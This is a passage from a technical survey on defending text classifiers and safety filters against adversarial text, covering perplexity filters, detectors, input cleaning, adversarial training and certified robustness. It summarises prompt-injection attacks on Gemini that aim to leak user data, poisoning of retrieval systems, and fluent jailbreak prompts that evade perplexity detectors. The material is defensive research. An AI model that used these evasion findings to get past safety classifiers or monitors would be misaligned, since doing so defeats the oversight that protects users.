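This head detects toxicity. Switching it off makes the classifier less likely to label comments toxic, which by itself corrects many of those false alarms. It also reduces accuracy on unaltered comments, from 79.9% to 68.3% on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off the two most vulnerable heads, accuracy fell by 1.7 points if 10% of the comments were toxic and by 36.9 points if 90% were.

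Given those last two figures, accuracy must have fallen by about 41 points on toxic comments and risen by about 3 on harmless ones. The drop in overall accuracy of at most 0.6 points that the paper emphasises applies to a test set in which about 8% of comments were toxic. A moderator who made this change would wrongly block fewer harmless comments under attack, but would let through far more ordinary abuse when there is no attack.

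The results on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups written by GPT-3, are more relevant to evasion because about half of the attacked texts came from the toxic class. Switching off a single attention head recovered about 24 points of accuracy at best for both BERT and RoBERTa. Retraining on altered examples worked better and did not reduce accuracy on unaltered text. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked texts to 58.9%, compared with 29.8% after switching off two heads. Switching off one of the 1,024 heads in Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, recovered 37.3 points on ToxiGen, but the researchers did not measure how much unaltered toxic text the classifier then missed.

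## Rejecting text that a language model finds unlikely

Defenders can also use a reference language model. A perplexity filter scores each incoming text and flags those above a threshold, which the operator then blocks or checks more closely. An evaluator can compare a changed text with the original, using a perplexity ratio or a limit on the drop in log-likelihood. The defender doesn't have the original, so the filter has to use an absolute score.

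### Choosing the threshold

The defender can set a threshold without examples of attacks. It collects ordinary texts of the kind the system receives, scores them, and decides what share it can tolerate flagging. For a false positive rate of 1% on 1,000 ordinary texts, the threshold is the score that only ten of them exceed.

When a filter's threshold is set for a low false positive rate, only a few texts determine it. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026), which studies attacks on language models, calibrates a filter on 735 real user prompts. At a false positive rate of 1%, only about seven of these prompts lie above the threshold, so by chance alone the true rate on similar prompts could be from about 0.5% to 2%.

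False alarms also affect some users more than others. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes that technical documentation, multilingual text and specialist jargon can have high perplexity. A filter with an average false positive rate of 1% may therefore flag far more than 1% of the messages from an engineer or someone who mixes two languages.

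### How many alarms are correct

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1% are altered, and its detector catches 80% of altered messages with a false positive rate of 1%.

- Of the 10,000 altered messages, it flags 8,000.
- Of the 990,000 ordinary messages, it flags 9,900.
- It flags 17,900 messages in total, and 45% of them are altered.

Deleting every flagged message would therefore remove more ordinary messages than altered ones. A second, more demanding check on the flagged messages may be practical, since they make up only 1.8% of the traffic.

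The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 0.1% of messages were altered, 7% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For 90% of alarms to be correct in the original example, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.09%. Research on altered text often allows a rate of 10%, which would produce 99,000 false alarms in this example.

### Whole texts, windows and chunks

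A single perplexity score for the whole text dilutes the effect of a short run of odd words. A windowed filter instead averages the scores within short stretches of text and uses the worst average. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind against instructions hidden in emails and calendar entries, which were meant to make an AI assistant leak its user's private data. With 20-token windows, the filter caught 81% of the attacks that contained random tokens without flagging any ordinary emails, and 90.5% at a false positive rate of 1%.

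Longer texts have more windows, and so more chances of a false alarm. If each window of ordinary text has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a text with 10 windows has a 1% chance of being flagged and one with 100 windows has a 9.5% chance. A windowed filter therefore needs a higher threshold for longer texts.

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for a system that looks up texts in a database and gives them to a language model. An attacker can mislead the model by planting false texts in the database. The filter splits each text into two chunks and flags the text if the difference between their log perplexities is unusually large, or if the higher of the two is unusually high. The second test is necessary because two equally garbled chunks may have the same log perplexity.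 The thresholds come from 1,000 texts sampled from the database.

The table shows the share of planted texts that each method caught, followed by its false positive rate, on three question-answering collections.

| Score | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 59.3% / 69.7% | 58.4% / 39.6% | 41.3% / 70.4% |
| Windows | 70.8% / 20.4% | 71.5% / 19.7% | 72.6% / 19.3% |
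| Two chunks | 89.3% / 4.3% | 65.0% / 2.5% | 70.5% / 4.6% |

On two of the collections, the whole-text filter flagged a larger share of the genuine texts than of the planted ones. Differences in false positive rates complicate the comparison between methods, but on HotpotQA the two-chunk filter caught almost as many planted texts as the windowed filter, with about a quarter as many false positives.

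### Rare words and unusual features

Synonym attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured this on IMDB reviews. The words that the PWWS attack replaced had typically appeared about 1,000 times in the training data, and their replacements about 80 times.

The FGWS detector replaces each rare word with the most common word that has a similar meaning, then runs the classifier again. If the classifier's confidence in its first answer falls by more than a set amount, FGWS flags the text. For example, the PWWS attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier called negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed the two words back to "smart" and "sweet", and the probability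 of "negative" fell to 0.1%. FGWS has an advantage over perplexity-based detection because it flags a genuine review for an unusual word only if the classifier's answer depends on that word.

*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) uses the classifier's own features instead of the words. Just before its final step, BERT represents a text as 768 numbers. The detector reduces these to 100, then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the training texts in each category, leaving out extreme cases that would distort the fit. It flags new texts that fall where the training texts were sparse.

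The table shows the share of altered texts that each of three detectors caught when the classifier was BERT and the false positive rate was 10%. A detector that flagged texts at random would also catch 10% of them.

| Attack and data | Perplexity | Word frequency (FGWS) | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, IMDB | 48.7% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| TFAdjusted, IMDB | 24.5% | 72.6% | 98.8% |
| PWWS, IMDB | 37.8% | 88.2% | 87.8% |
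| BAE, IMDB | 27.0% | 62.1% | 93.8% |
| TextFooler, AG News | 75.7% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| BAE, AG News | 31.2% | 64.3% | 96.6% |
| TextFooler, SST-2 | 31.7% | 60.8% | 66.1% |
| BAE, SST-2 | 22.2% | 34.7% | 48.0% |

Perplexity did worst in every row. It caught half as many of TFAdjusted's texts as of TextFooler's, so the tighter limits that made the attack's texts more acceptable to readers also made them harder for the filter to catch. It also missed most of BAE's texts, presumably because BAE takes its replacements from a language model. All three detectors did poorly on the short reviews in SST-2.

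The figures for FGWS may be somewhat too high. Yoo, Jang and colleagues tuned it separately on examples of each attack, and it caught 92.1% of PWWS texts when the classifier was RoBERTa. Mozes and colleagues tuned it on a simpler attack, and it caught 76.4% in a similar test.

Even at 96.6%, the density detector would be of limited use on its own. If 1% of messages were altered and the false positive rate were 10%, only 9% of its alarms would be correct.

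### Nonsense and fluent text

Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, show how much a perplexity filter's usefulness depends on the kind of text it has to catch. They generated texts that a model wrongly judged to match a query or document. This is the reverse of an adversarial example, because the texts differ in meaning but the model treats them as the same. One version of the attack ignored fluency and produced nonsense. Another used a language model to choose words, so the result read more naturally.

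The last two columns of the table show how much real text a filter would discard to catch 90% of the attack's texts.

| Task | Success, nonsense | Success, fluent | Real text lost, nonsense | Real text lost, fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 97.8% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| Paraphrases (Quora) | 97.3% | 88.8% | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Document search, top ten | 49.9% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 13.7% |
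| Chat replies, first choice | 99.8% | 86.0% | 5.2% | 93.8% |
| News summaries, first choice | 99.4% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 59.8% |

Filtering out nonsense discarded almost no real data, but filtering out the fluent attack texts was impractical on two tasks. On those tasks, Song and colleagues' filter discarded 86.5% to 94.9% of the real data, depending on the task and on whether the filter had to catch 80% or 90% of the attack's texts.

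Fluency also made the attack less effective, but not on every task. On MRPC, the fluent attack worked as well as the nonsensical one. In document search, it got only 12.3% of irrelevant articles into the top ten, compared with 49.9% for the nonsensical attack, and the filter could still catch most of its texts at a moderate false-positive rate.

DeepMind's tests found a similar contrast. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a false positive rate of 1%, the perplexity filter caught 69% of the attacks from a method called Beam Search, which adds random tokens to its instructions. It caught none from TAP and Actor Critic, two methods that write ordinary sentences. Shi and colleagues then ran the attacks on Gemini 2.0, with the following success rates:

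| Attack | No filter | Filter added after the attack was built | Attack built against the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |

Each figure is for the most successful of several texts, so one text that passes the filter is enough. This may explain why Beam Search still succeeded 97.8% of the time. In a published example, its random tokens also follow a long passage of normal English, which would reduce their effect on a score for the whole text.

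TAP and Beam Search were less successful when built against the filter. Shi and colleagues suspect that the filter guided the search poorly. But an attacker could use the texts built without the filter, so the higher of the last two figures in each row is the better estimate of the risk. By that measure, the filter barely affected two of the three attacks.

Newer studies of attacks on language models also show that these filters can miss fluent prompts. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% flagged all the successful random-token prompts but missed a third of those written with a language model's help. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent prompts meant to make a model break its rules, at any of five thresholds.

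### When altered text scores better than real text

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* uses AUC to report how well perplexity separates genuine documents from planted ones that a language model wrote from scratch. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted document has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

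Perplexity had an AUC of 0.548 on Natural Questions, which made it almost useless there. Its AUC on HotpotQA was 0.760, which still meant many false alarms at any practical threshold. On financial texts the AUC was 0.197, because the planted documents usually had lower perplexity than the genuine ones. A filter that flagged high perplexity would mostly have removed genuine financial advice.

Reversing the rule to flag low scores would raise the AUC to 0.803 on financial texts but lower it to 0.240 on HotpotQA. The defender would have to know in advance which rule suits the incoming text. An attacker could also get past the reversed rule by adding a few unusual words.

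Detectors of AI-generated text already look for text that is too predictable, and they can mistake altered human writing for AI output. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine such detectors to a false positive rate of 1%. Three of them then flagged 14% to 20% of paraphrased human documents, and one detector that relies on log-likelihood flagged 98% of human documents with invisible characters inserted. An honest email could therefore be blocked because its writer used a paraphrasing tool to improve it.

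### Attackers who know about the filter

If a filter has score s and threshold t, the changed text x′ must satisfy s(x′) ≤ t as well as stay in the allowed set and fool the classifier. An attacker with the same reference model can compute s without querying the target. The attacker can discard candidates that score too high or, as GBDA does, include a fluency penalty in the search. The resulting texts score like ordinary text, so any threshold on s that catches them also flags ordinary text.

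Keeping the reference model secret offers some protection, but probably not much. Different language models assign low probability to mostly the same phrases, and the attacker can aim for a score well below the likely threshold.

Detectors of adversarial images had this problem earlier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and showed that all of them could be bypassed. Many failed even against attackers who didn't know which defence was in use.

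Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why reliable detection is so difficult. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts ordinary texts and, for any text within four word swaps of an ordinary one, either answers correctly or raises an alarm. It can then be turned into a classifier that withstands two swaps without raising alarms:

1. Take the text that arrived, which an attacker may have changed by up to two swaps.
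2. Search all texts within two swaps of it for one that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, because the original is among them.
3. Return the classifier's answer for that text. It lies within four swaps of the original and the detector accepted it, so the answer must be correct.

The search would take far too long in practice, but the argument helps check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known, so those results were probably overstated.

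Changing a text to evade one detector can make it easier for another to catch. Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text near the boundary between two categories, where the density detector can catch it because few training texts are nearby. When Yoo, Jang and colleagues made TextFooler continue beyond that point, the density detector's AUC on IMDB fell from 0.977 to 0.947, but the perplexity detector's rose from 0.769 to 0.790. An attacker with full access to the model could evade the density detector completely, but with more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the original.

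An attacker can also set off false alarms on purpose. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) adds words that make a detector flag a text even though the classifier still labels it correctly. The attack lowered the accuracy of the FGWS detector by an average of 48 percentage points on AG News and 71 on IMDB, while the classifier became slightly more accurate. An operator who saw constant alarms on texts the classifier labeled correctly might well switch the detector off.

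### When a filter is still worth having

Supporters of filtering can reply that a filter doesn't have to catch every attack. Ruling out the strangest texts leaves the attacker fewer options and makes a successful attack harder to find. There is good evidence for this when attackers can only swap words. When Mozes and colleagues restricted attacks to replacements as common as the original words, the attacks became much weaker because there were fewer candidates. Wang, Bao and colleagues used a trained detector to set a limit that roughly halved TextFooler's success rate on MR.

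How much a language-model filter helps depends on how many versions of the text remain after filtering. Jia and colleagues' rule allowed 10^31 versions of the median IMDB review, so a filter that rejected all but one in a million would still leave 10^25. A short message that must contain a particular product name and offer has far fewer possible versions, so the same filter might leave none that fool the classifier.

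The reply is weaker when the attacker can rewrite the whole message, because fluent rewriting is cheap. In *From Insight to Exploit*, attacks using GPT-4o cost between 1.5 and 7 cents per text, with up to eight rounds of feedback. Rewriting a million messages individually would therefore cost $15,000 to $70,000, which could matter to a spammer who earns very little per message. But a spammer who can send one successful version to everyone pays for only one rewrite. A perplexity filter adds almost no cost for phishers who already write their emails with a language model.

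How strict the threshold can be also depends on the type of ordinary text. A filter can use a strict threshold on a company's formal invoices, which resemble one another, as long as the operator updates the filter when the invoices change. In a comment section full of typos and slang, a strict threshold would reject too many ordinary comments.

A filter is more useful alongside a test that the attacker can't avoid by writing better. A text planted in a database has to resemble the expected question, or the system won't retrieve it. Cheng and colleagues therefore also flag texts that are unusually similar to the question. On MS-MARCO, adding this test to the two-chunk filter raised the share of planted texts caught from 65.0% to 92.4% and the false positive rate from 2.5% to 3.9%.

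The combined filter still caught 93.3% of planted texts on MS-MARCO when GPT-4 wrote them. However, GPT-4's instructions didn't mention the filter, and the attack didn't use the filter's scores to improve its texts. An attacker who searched for texts that pass all the tests would probably do better, although improving one score might worsen another.

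## Cleaning the input, robust training and proofs of robustness

A perplexity filter rejects suspicious text, but a defender can also accept the text and try to classify it correctly. The defender can undo the attacker's changes before classification, or train the classifier so that the changes no longer affect the predicted label. For certain kinds of change, researchers can prove that the label will stay the same.

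### Restoring the characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a numeric code to every character, often has several ways to store what a reader sees as one character. "Å" can be a single code, or the code for "A" followed by a code for the ring. Normalisation converts these variants to a single version. NFC normalisation does only this, while NFKC also replaces stylised characters, so a Gothic "T" becomes a plain one. As *Data interference* (2025) explains, NFKC can destroy information, because a raised or lowered digit becomes an ordinary one. For example, "10²" becomes "102".

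Neither form helps against look-alike letters from different alphabets. The Latin "c" and the Cyrillic "с" are separate letters, and *Stringalign* (2026), a paper on automatic transcription, notes that normalisation can't give such pairs the same code. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested NFKC as protection for a detector of AI-generated text. Look-alike letters fooled the detector 41% of the time with or without NFKC.

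The defender therefore needs a table that matches each look-alike with its Latin counterpart. Unicode publishes a long list of confusable characters, but *Attacking Only Half the Data* found that a shorter, hand-picked table worked better. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, while the short table removed 61.8%. But the full list didn't restore detection, and it made four of nine detectors misclassify more human-written text as AI-generated, even when the text was unaltered. The short table caused no such increase. This is probably because the full list also treats some ordinary characters as confusable, such as the digit "1" and the letter "l", and so changes text that nobody has attacked.

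Cleaning works very well when the attacker has changed only the characters. In the same study, it cut one detector's false alarms on human documents with invisible characters from 98.5% to 1.0%. Detection of AI-generated text with look-alike letters recovered to between 86% and 104% of its normal level, depending on the detector. When the attack also swapped words, detection recovered to between 16% and 91%, because cleaning doesn't restore the original words.

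A thorough cleaning program can damage text in languages other than English. *DeBERTa-ConPara*'s (2026) program replaces look-alike characters, simplifies quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses extra spaces. Stripping accents turns the Spanish "papá" (dad) into "papa" (potato). The study also found that text should be cleaned only when the classifier is in use. Cleaning the training texts as well removes the altered examples the classifier could learn from.

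### A competition with known attacks

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which nine teams submitted 23 detectors of AI-generated text. The teams had the code for all 11 attacks in advance. The table shows the share of AI-generated documents that the detectors caught at a false positive rate of 5%. Leidos and Pangram won jointly.

| Change to the document | Average detector | Leidos (best version) | Pangram |
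|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Look-alike characters | 49.2% | 97.3% | 91.9% |
| Paraphrase | 60.6% | 92.3% | 91.6% |
| Synonyms | 61.3% | 98.6% | 96.2% |
| Misspellings | 66.8% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Invisible spaces | 67.9% | 92.7% | 99.3% |

Look-alike characters were the hardest attack for the average detector, and Dugan and colleagues conclude that they are difficult to resist without cleaning the input. But Leidos, whose system description mentions only training, did better on them than Pangram, which normalised all incoming text. Training was less dependable, though, as Leidos's four versions caught between 86.1% and 97.3% of documents with look-alikes and between 78.8% and 92.7% of those with invisible spaces.

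Some detectors did better on altered text than unaltered text. An old detector from OpenAI caught 55.7% of the unaltered documents but 99.9% of those with invisible spaces. The attacks altered the AI-generated documents, so a detector could score well by treating strange characters as a sign of AI. In ordinary use, such a detector might also flag a human's text that had picked up invisible characters when copied from a web page.

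Paraphrases and synonyms are harder to clean away because they use normal words and the defender doesn't know which words the attacker replaced.

### Correcting and rewriting the words

The phishing and toxicity tests showed that spelling correction can undo many machine-made typos, but it causes more false alarms and does little against misspellings that people invent. It also doesn't fix a wrong word that is spelled correctly.

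A trained rewriter can also replace whole words. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) ran TextFooler on a classifier's training texts and kept every intermediate version. An attack that changed three words one after another gave three altered texts, each paired with the same original. They trained T5, the language model that Roth's group used for its attack, to turn the altered texts back into the originals. They also included unaltered texts paired with themselves so that the rewriter would learn to leave ordinary text alone.

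The rewriter processes text before it reaches the classifier, which needs no retraining. On SST-2, it improved robustness by more than 4 percentage points over the best rival defence and reduced accuracy on unaltered text by 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the rival. A rewriter trained on film reviews also improved the robustness of a news classifier by more than 10 points.

These figures need careful reading because Gupta and colleagues define accuracy under attack as 100% minus the attack success rate, which leaves out texts that the classifier already got wrong. If a classifier gets 40% of texts right and an attack succeeds on 30% of those, this measure gives 70%, although the classifier still gets only 28% of all texts right. On one task, the defence that scored best on this measure was close to random guessing on unaltered text.

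The five attacks in the study replaced words or characters rather than rewriting whole sentences, which leaves odd words for a rewriter to detect. An attack that used a language model to rewrite the text fluently would leave much less to correct.

### Training on altered text

The simplest form of robust training is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training texts with their original labels. Jia and colleagues added four random versions of each IMDB review, drawn from the allowed set. Accuracy under a genetic-algorithm attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2%. Adding up to 64 versions per review still didn't produce high robustness. With a median of 10^31 allowed versions per review, a random sample will rarely include the few that do the most harm. Augmentation worked better on SNLI, where the attacker could change only one short sentence, and raised accuracy under attack from about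 40% to about 70%.

Adversarial training replaces the random versions with ones that an attack has found against the current classifier. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned language models into classifiers and trained them in rounds. In each round, they attacked the latest version of the model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. Their main attack keeps the original text and adds ten tokens to the end, chosen using gradients. The tokens don't have to make sense. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

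Larger models trained against additions at the end of a text also resisted most additions placed 90% of the way through. But no model of any size reliably resisted additions at the beginning, where the "magic words" in Tang and Li's spam tests worked best.

### Whether larger classifiers are more robust

Before adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. Howe and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models from 2023, at sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Qwen2.5, a newer family tested at up to 14 billion parameters, also became more robust with size on film reviews but not on spam.

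Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become equally robust, but each round took so much more computation that they used more in total. For a model of any given size, doubling both the attacker's and the defender's computation raised the attack success rate.

The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if the trend continues. This extrapolates well beyond the model sizes they tested. Both model families date from before 2025, and the results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

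### Training against a limited opponent

An opponent that is too free can make adversarial training worse. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, treat training as a game. The defender chooses a classifier first. The attacker sees it and changes its spam to evade it, subject to

cosine(changed text, original text) ≥ δ

The defender chooses the classifier with the lowest total error on ordinary data and on the attacker's best reply. If the attacker has several equally good replies, the defender assumes the attacker will choose the most harmful one.

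In one example, the attacker rewords a warning that an account "has been compromised" to say that it "is in danger". The new text has a cosine similarity of 0.992 with the original and evades the classifier. A string of random letters evades it more effectively, but its similarity is 0.735. Without the similarity limit, the attacker in the game would choose the random letters, and the classifier would train against messages that no spammer would send.

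Benfield and colleagues trained on the earliest 2,000 texts from a collection of emails and another of online reviews, then tested on texts from later years. The limited game beat ordinary training every year, but these results use the best settings for each year, which a filter's operator couldn't have known in advance. The limited game did slightly better than a game with no limit, and its results varied much less between random starting points.

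The loosest of the three thresholds tested, 0.9, did worst. The main comparison with the unlimited game used 0.999, which would reject even the harmless rewording in the example. The scores may not carry over exactly, because the example uses vectors of 128 numbers and the experiments use vectors of 512. The attacker in the game also changes the vectors directly, so there may be no actual email with the vector it chooses.

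### Interval bounds on a small example

Unlike training against known attacks, a proof of robustness can rule out a better attack if it covers every text in the allowed set. Interval bound propagation is one way to get such a proof without checking the texts one by one.

Suppose a review consists of one word, "good", and the attacker may replace it with "great" or "fine". A small network receives two numbers for each word, x1 and x2, and computes

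- a = max(0, 2 × x1 − x2)
- b = max(0, x2 − x1 + 1)
- score = a − b

A positive score means a favourable review.

| Word | x1 | x2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| great | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| fine | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The method doesn't use the three scores in the last column. Instead, it does the following:

1. Put a box around the vectors of all three words. In this box, x1 lies between 2 and 4, and x2 between 1 and 2.
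2. Find the range of each value in the next layer. The lowest possible a combines the smallest x1 with the largest x2, which gives 2, and the highest is 7. In the same way, b lies between 0 and 1.
3. Find the lowest possible score, which is the lowest a minus the highest b, or 2 − 1 = 1.

The lowest score is positive, so no allowed word can change the label. In a longer text, each word has its own box and all the boxes go through the network together, so one calculation covers every combination of substitutes.

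The bound of 1 is lower than the score of any of the three words because the box also contains points that aren't words. The bound comes from the corner where x1 and x2 are both 2. If the network subtracted 2 from every score, the three words would still have positive scores (3, 4 and 1), but the bound would be −1 and the proof would fail. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists.

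### Jia and colleagues' results

The bounds for networks trained in the ordinary way are too loose to prove much, so in 2019 Jia and colleagues made the bound part of training. They minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary error and the worst error that the boxes allow, with a weight of 0.8 on the worst error for IMDB. Training began with small boxes and gradually enlarged them to full size. It also rearranged the word vectors so that the boxes fitted more tightly. Without this rearrangement, the best certified accuracy on development data was 52.2%.

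The table shows results for a convolutional network (CNN) on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

A better attack could lower the figures in the middle column, but even the best possible attack can't push accuracy below the certified figure. Accuracy against the best possible attack is therefore between 74.2% and 75.0% for the network trained with interval bounds, and between 0.3% and 35.2% for the one trained with data augmentation.

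Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and took two to four times as long. Checking the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack.

Jia and colleagues applied their likelihood rule only in testing, to keep the network from adapting to one language model. A network trained with the rule could have failed on a neighbour that this model rejected but another model, or a human reader, would accept. But training without the rule meant the network also had to resist some substitutes that make no sense in context, which may have contributed to the loss of accuracy. The 74.2% still depends on the language model, because the rule determined which substitutes the test included.

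Interval bounds can become exponentially looser as a network gains layers, and they fit transformers such as BERT poorly, according to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022). Zhao and colleagues used intervals only in a shallow first stage, added random noise to that stage's output, and certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews.

### Randomised smoothing with synonyms

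Smoothing avoids the problem with depth because it uses only the classifier's outputs. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes many copies of a text, replacing each word with one drawn at random from a list of up to 100 related words. The classifier labels every copy, and SAFER returns the most common label.

Suppose an attacker replaces "good" with "great", and the two words' lists share 95 of their 100 entries. The random copies then have the same distribution as before, except for 5% of the draws at that position. If a second swap involves lists that share 90%, the part of the distribution that stays the same is

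0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

Each label's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 14.5 percentage points. In the worst case, the leading label loses 14.5 points and the runner-up gains 14.5, so a lead of more than 29 points cannot be overturned. A vote of 80% to 20% gives a certificate, but 60% to 40% does not.

Ye and colleagues build the lists from groups of words connected through synonyms. If a group has no more than 100 words, they all share the same list, so replacing one with another can't affect the vote. If each pair of lists shared only 99% of its entries and an attacker could change 100 words, only 37% of the distribution would be certain to stay the same, which is too little to certify a long text.

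Longer lists cover more groups completely, but they also make the random copies less like the original. With a convolutional network on IMDB, the results were:

| Maximum list length | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35% with BERT. An ordinary BERT classifier got 91% of unaltered reviews right, but only 20.1% when TextFooler attacked it. On Amazon reviews, certified accuracy was only 24.92% in a test with the convolutional network, though this was higher than the 14.00% from interval bounds.

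These certificates can't be compared directly with the 74.2% from 2019, because the two studies used different synonyms. When Ye and colleagues ran the 2019 method with their own synonym table, it certified 79.74% of IMDB reviews. Smoothing estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

### Certificates for inserted and deleted words

Synonym certificates don't cover attacks that add or remove words. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a form of smoothing that covers them, and *CERT-ED* (2024) applied it to text classification. The method makes many copies of a text, deletes words at random from each, and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions for these copies.

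Suppose each word has a 90% chance of deletion and the attacker replaces one word. In 90% of random copies, the replaced word is gone and the copy is the same as one made from the original. The attacker can therefore affect at most 10% of the vote. If the correct label has a share μ of the vote and the attacker makes r edits, its share afterwards is at least

μ − 1 + 0.9^r

With two categories, the label is guaranteed not to change as long as this value is above 0.5. A 90% vote certifies the label against at most four edits (0.9 − 1 + 0.656 = 0.556), and a unanimous vote certifies it against at most six.

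Deleting 90% of the words leaves about 13 from the average Yelp review, so the classifier loses much of its information. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, improved the method by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts, which can better afford the loss. They used RoBERTa to predict the number of stars in Yelp reviews:

| Method | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Average number of word edits certified |
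|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 69.25% | None |
| Fixed deletion rate | 58.57% | 0.75 |
| Rate depends on length | 56.98% | 0.99 |

The classifier lost 12 percentage points of accuracy for a guarantee that covers one word on average. Each prediction required 1,000 runs of the classifier, and each certificate required another 4,000.

Huang and colleagues emphasise that their method increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 134-word review and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this corresponds to only four or five more edits. Replacing one word already gives 6.7 million versions, nearly all of them nonsense, and each further edit multiplies the number by a few million.

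A much faster method limits how far each edit can move a network's score. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built this limit into convolutional networks, so certifying a text takes only one run of the network. On AG News, they certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two.

Smoothing can in principle certify a model of any size, since it needs only the model's answers. *CluCERT* (2025) extends it to large language models, using copies of the text with some words replaced by similar ones. The number of runs is a greater obstacle for these models than for smaller ones. At 5,000 runs per message, certifying a million messages would take five billion runs.

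### The scope of a certificate

A certificate covers only the texts in its allowed set. The 2019 certificates from interval bounds cover replacing words with neighbours from a fixed list, but not misspellings, added sentences or paraphrases. On IMDB, Jia and colleagues also deleted all words outside a 50,000-word vocabulary before classification, because the attacker couldn't change those words and the network would have learned to rely on them. If an attacker misspelled "terrible", this step would probably delete the word, and the certificate wouldn't apply.

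Free rewriting soon goes beyond the changes that any current method allows for. In TREPAT's example, changing "is resulting in" to "has caused" alone takes three word edits, but the average certificate on Yelp reviews covers only one.

An allowed set can also be too large. A certificate against any single-word edit covers the change from "The film is good" to "The film is bad", so a classifier with this certificate must give both sentences the same label. For a short text, a certificate based on edit distance may therefore guarantee a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for preserving meaning.

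## When the reference data is old or comes from a different kind of text

A limit on the number of edits needs no reference data, so it works the same way in any year and on any kind of text. Most other limits depend on text or human judgements collected at a particular time and from particular sources. These limits can start giving wrong answers even if the program that applies them hasn't changed.

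### What can go out of date

| Part of the limit | Reference data | Likely error when the data is old |
|---|---|---|
| Reference language model | Training text up to some date | Gives new names and phrases low probabilities |
| Synonym table | A dictionary, or the text behind a set of word vectors | Lacks new words and new senses of old words |
| Grammar rules | The conventions of edited prose | Counts new usage as errors |
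| Threshold | Scores or human ratings for one collection of texts | Flags too many ordinary texts, or too few |

Recent attacks still use old language models and word vectors. Guo and colleagues' 2026 attack measures perplexity with GPT-2, from 2019, and Liang and colleagues' 2026 attack takes its candidates from the counter-fitted vectors of 2016. The original BERT and RoBERTa predate the pandemic, so they contain almost nothing about "COVID-19" or "lockdown", as Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues point out in *TimeLMs* (2022).

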